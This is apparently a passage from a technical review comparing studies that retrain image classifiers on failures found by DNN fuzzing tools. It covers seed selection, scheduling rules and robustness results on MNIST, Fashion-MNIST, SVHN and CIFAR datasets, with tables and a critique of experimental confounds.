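In the RobOT paper, retraining on RobOT's images improved robustness by 50.65% more than retraining on the same number of DeepGini's. This percentage is relative to DeepGini's gain. If retraining on DeepGini's images raised accuracy on the attack images by 40 percentage points, a gain 50.65% larger would be about 60 points. RobOT's lead ranged from 30% to 85% across the four image collections. The 85% cannot be in percentage points, because the average gain from RobOT's images was only 48 points.

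The comparison concerns which failures to keep after a test, so it gives little evidence about which seeds to start from. It does suggest that uncertainty is a poor way to choose training images. The uncertain images that DeepGini picked often had a lower loss, and many were probably so close to the decision boundary that a small shift in it would correct them.

In a second experiment, RobOT and ADAPT each had 20 minutes to generate failures. The gains are in percentage points, again on attack images.

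| Dataset | Failures: RobOT | Failures: ADAPT | Gain: RobOT | Gain: ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0 | 54.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0 | 27.2 |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4 | 20.5 |

ADAPT found 18% to 72% more failures than RobOT, but retraining on them helped less on every dataset. Part of RobOT's lead may come from how the retrained models were checked, because RobOT pushes images towards a wrong label much as the attacks used in the check do, while much of ADAPT's search is aimed at raising coverage. *QuoTe* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from the same team as RobOT, later extended the approach to fairness and to tabular data.

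### Retraining on failures from different seeds

To test the effect of the seeds directly, Zhi and colleagues retrained networks on failures from nine kinds of seed set, each time adding failures equal to 1% to 10% of the training set. They chose half of these failures from the high end of the FOSC scale and half from the low end. They then tested the retrained networks on held-out failures from all the tools and, separately, on FGSM and PGD images.

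The table shows average accuracy in percent, first on held-out failures and then on attack images.

| Dataset | Low PCS | Random | High PCS | Large gradient | Chosen for KMNC | Coverage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57.5; 23.6 | 52.4; 21.7 | 48.6; 21.4 | 53.7; 19.7 | 58.3; 19.5 | 63.3; 20.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.9; 12.0 | 49.1; 10.9 | 46.7; 11.6 | 41.4; 11.7 | 52.6; 11.3 | 51.0; 12.4 |
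| SVHN | 41.4; 5.6 | 48.7; 5.8 | 50.5; 5.3 | 43.5; 5.0 | 48.9; 6.6 | 44.4; 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.6; 23.2 | 48.7; 21.2 | 52.5; 22.7 | 51.6; 22.5 | 50.6; 21.6 | 52.8; 21.1 |
| Average | 46.6; 16.1 | 49.7; 14.9 | 49.6; 15.3 | 47.6; 14.7 | 52.6; 14.8 | 52.9; 14.9 |

On the three datasets other than MNIST, low-PCS seeds gave the worst result of the nine on held-out failures. Even the most confident seeds, which usually lead to the fewest failures, gave failures that were better for retraining on those datasets. On attack images, low-PCS seeds had the highest average, but beat random seeds by only about one point. Zhi and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages, so a lead that small could be due to chance.

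No strategy was consistently best. The coverage-first strategy had the best average on held-out failures but did worse than random selection on SVHN. Seeds with large loss gradients did worse than random ones on both averages, although the researchers had chosen them specifically to improve robustness.

These results compare equal numbers of failures, which removes the main advantage of low-PCS seeds. In an hour of testing, a developer would find more failures with low-PCS seeds and could retrain on all of them. In the RobOT experiments, robustness rose steadily as the retraining set grew from 1% to 10% of the available images, so the extra failures might make up for each one being less useful. Zhi and colleagues did not test this.

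### Retraining results by scheduling rule

Vekariya and colleagues report much larger gains. They retrained each network on failures from runs guided by one coverage criterion, then tested it on failures from runs guided by others. Average accuracy on these held-out images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on the original test set fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

Those averages cover the different coverage criteria, which hardly affected the result, but apparently not all three scheduling rules. The rule mattered a great deal on CIFAR-100:

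| Scheduling rule | Seeds that led to a failure | Gain on held-out failures |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | 10.3% | 24.0 points |
| DeepHunter | about 82% | 77.4 points |
| Equalized Sampling | 99.4% | 84.1 points |

TensorFuzz had the smallest gains on every dataset. Training on its failures also reduced accuracy on the original test images, by 21 points on average and by 43 points on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to mutants of a few seeds. DeepHunter and Equalized Sampling gave similar gains on MNIST and GTSRB, and DeepHunter was slightly ahead on SVHN.

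The gains should not be compared directly with those of Zhi and colleagues, because the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhi and colleagues | Vekariya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting seeds | 200, or 500 for SVHN | every correctly classified test image |
| Mutations | within pixel limits | fog, blur and others, without pixel limits |
| Failures available for retraining | up to 10% of the training set's size | hundreds of thousands per dataset |
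| Held-out failures | from several tools | from the same tool with other coverage criteria |
| Separate test with attacks | yes | no |

The 77.5 points therefore correspond to the accuracies of around 50% in the earlier study, not to the 15% on attack images. The amount of training data alone could explain much of the remaining gap. Even if the 923,289 CIFAR-100 failures were divided among all 21 combinations of criterion and scheduling rule, each run would have about 44,000, more than the 40,000 images in the original training set.

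Shared seeds are another likely cause. Every run started from the same test images, and with Equalized Sampling nearly all the CIFAR-100 seeds led to failures, so most held-out failures must have shared a seed with at least one retraining image. This could also explain part of the difference between scheduling rules, since a network retrained on TensorFuzz's failures had seen mutants of far fewer seeds.

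The check on the original test set has the same problem, because those images were the seeds. Retraining on their mutants gives the network labelled versions of the images it is then tested on, so the average loss of 0.37 points probably underestimates the loss on new images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 even rose by 3.4 points with Equalized Sampling. The network already classified the seeds correctly, so it must have learned to classify some other images too. But retraining also gave it labelled versions of 7,400 real images outside its training set, and that extra data might have helped without any fuzzing.

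### Why more failures may not help more

One explanation is that failures from the same seed are repetitive, so a hundred mutants of one badly written 8 may improve the network little more than ten would. The TensorFuzz results support this, but not conclusively, because the scheduling rules also produced different numbers of failures. Repetition may also have affected the comparison between low-PCS and random seeds. For MNIST, the largest retraining set needed 6,000 failures, but no tool averaged more than about 3,900 from 200 random seeds in the main experiment, so Zhi and colleagues must have combined runs or made them longer. If they combined runs from different random sets, the random failures came from more seeds than the low-PCS failures did.

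Low-PCS seeds may also exercise too little of the network. On Fashion-MNIST, the three kinds of seed set with the lowest k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) under DeepHunter also gave the three lowest accuracies on held-out failures. On MNIST, however, low-PCS seeds had the lowest coverage and still beat random ones. Nobody has varied coverage while keeping the failures otherwise the same.

The strength of failures has been tested more directly. In nearly all of the RobOT comparisons, choosing failures by FOSC, a measure of strength, worked better than choosing them by uncertainty. But when Zhi and colleagues applied the FOSC rule to failures from every kind of seed, the results on held-out failures still differed clearly between kinds, so strength as FOSC measures it does not fully explain the differences.

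A mismatch between retraining and testing matters. The networks that did well on attack images in the RobOT experiments did much worse on failures from other tools, and low-PCS seeds ranked last on one of Zhi and colleagues' checks and first on the other. Huang and colleagues' retraining results are consistent with this, since the way of altering images mattered more than the seeds on SVHN.

Some failures may also have the wrong label, which neither seed study tested. If a mutation turns an unclear 4 into a 9 and the image keeps its original label, retraining teaches the network to call a 9 a 4. Low-confidence seeds seem more likely than others to produce such errors. Zhi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not guarantee that people would recognise their test images. If a fifth of 6,000 failures had the wrong label, the developer would be adding 1,200 errors to the training data.
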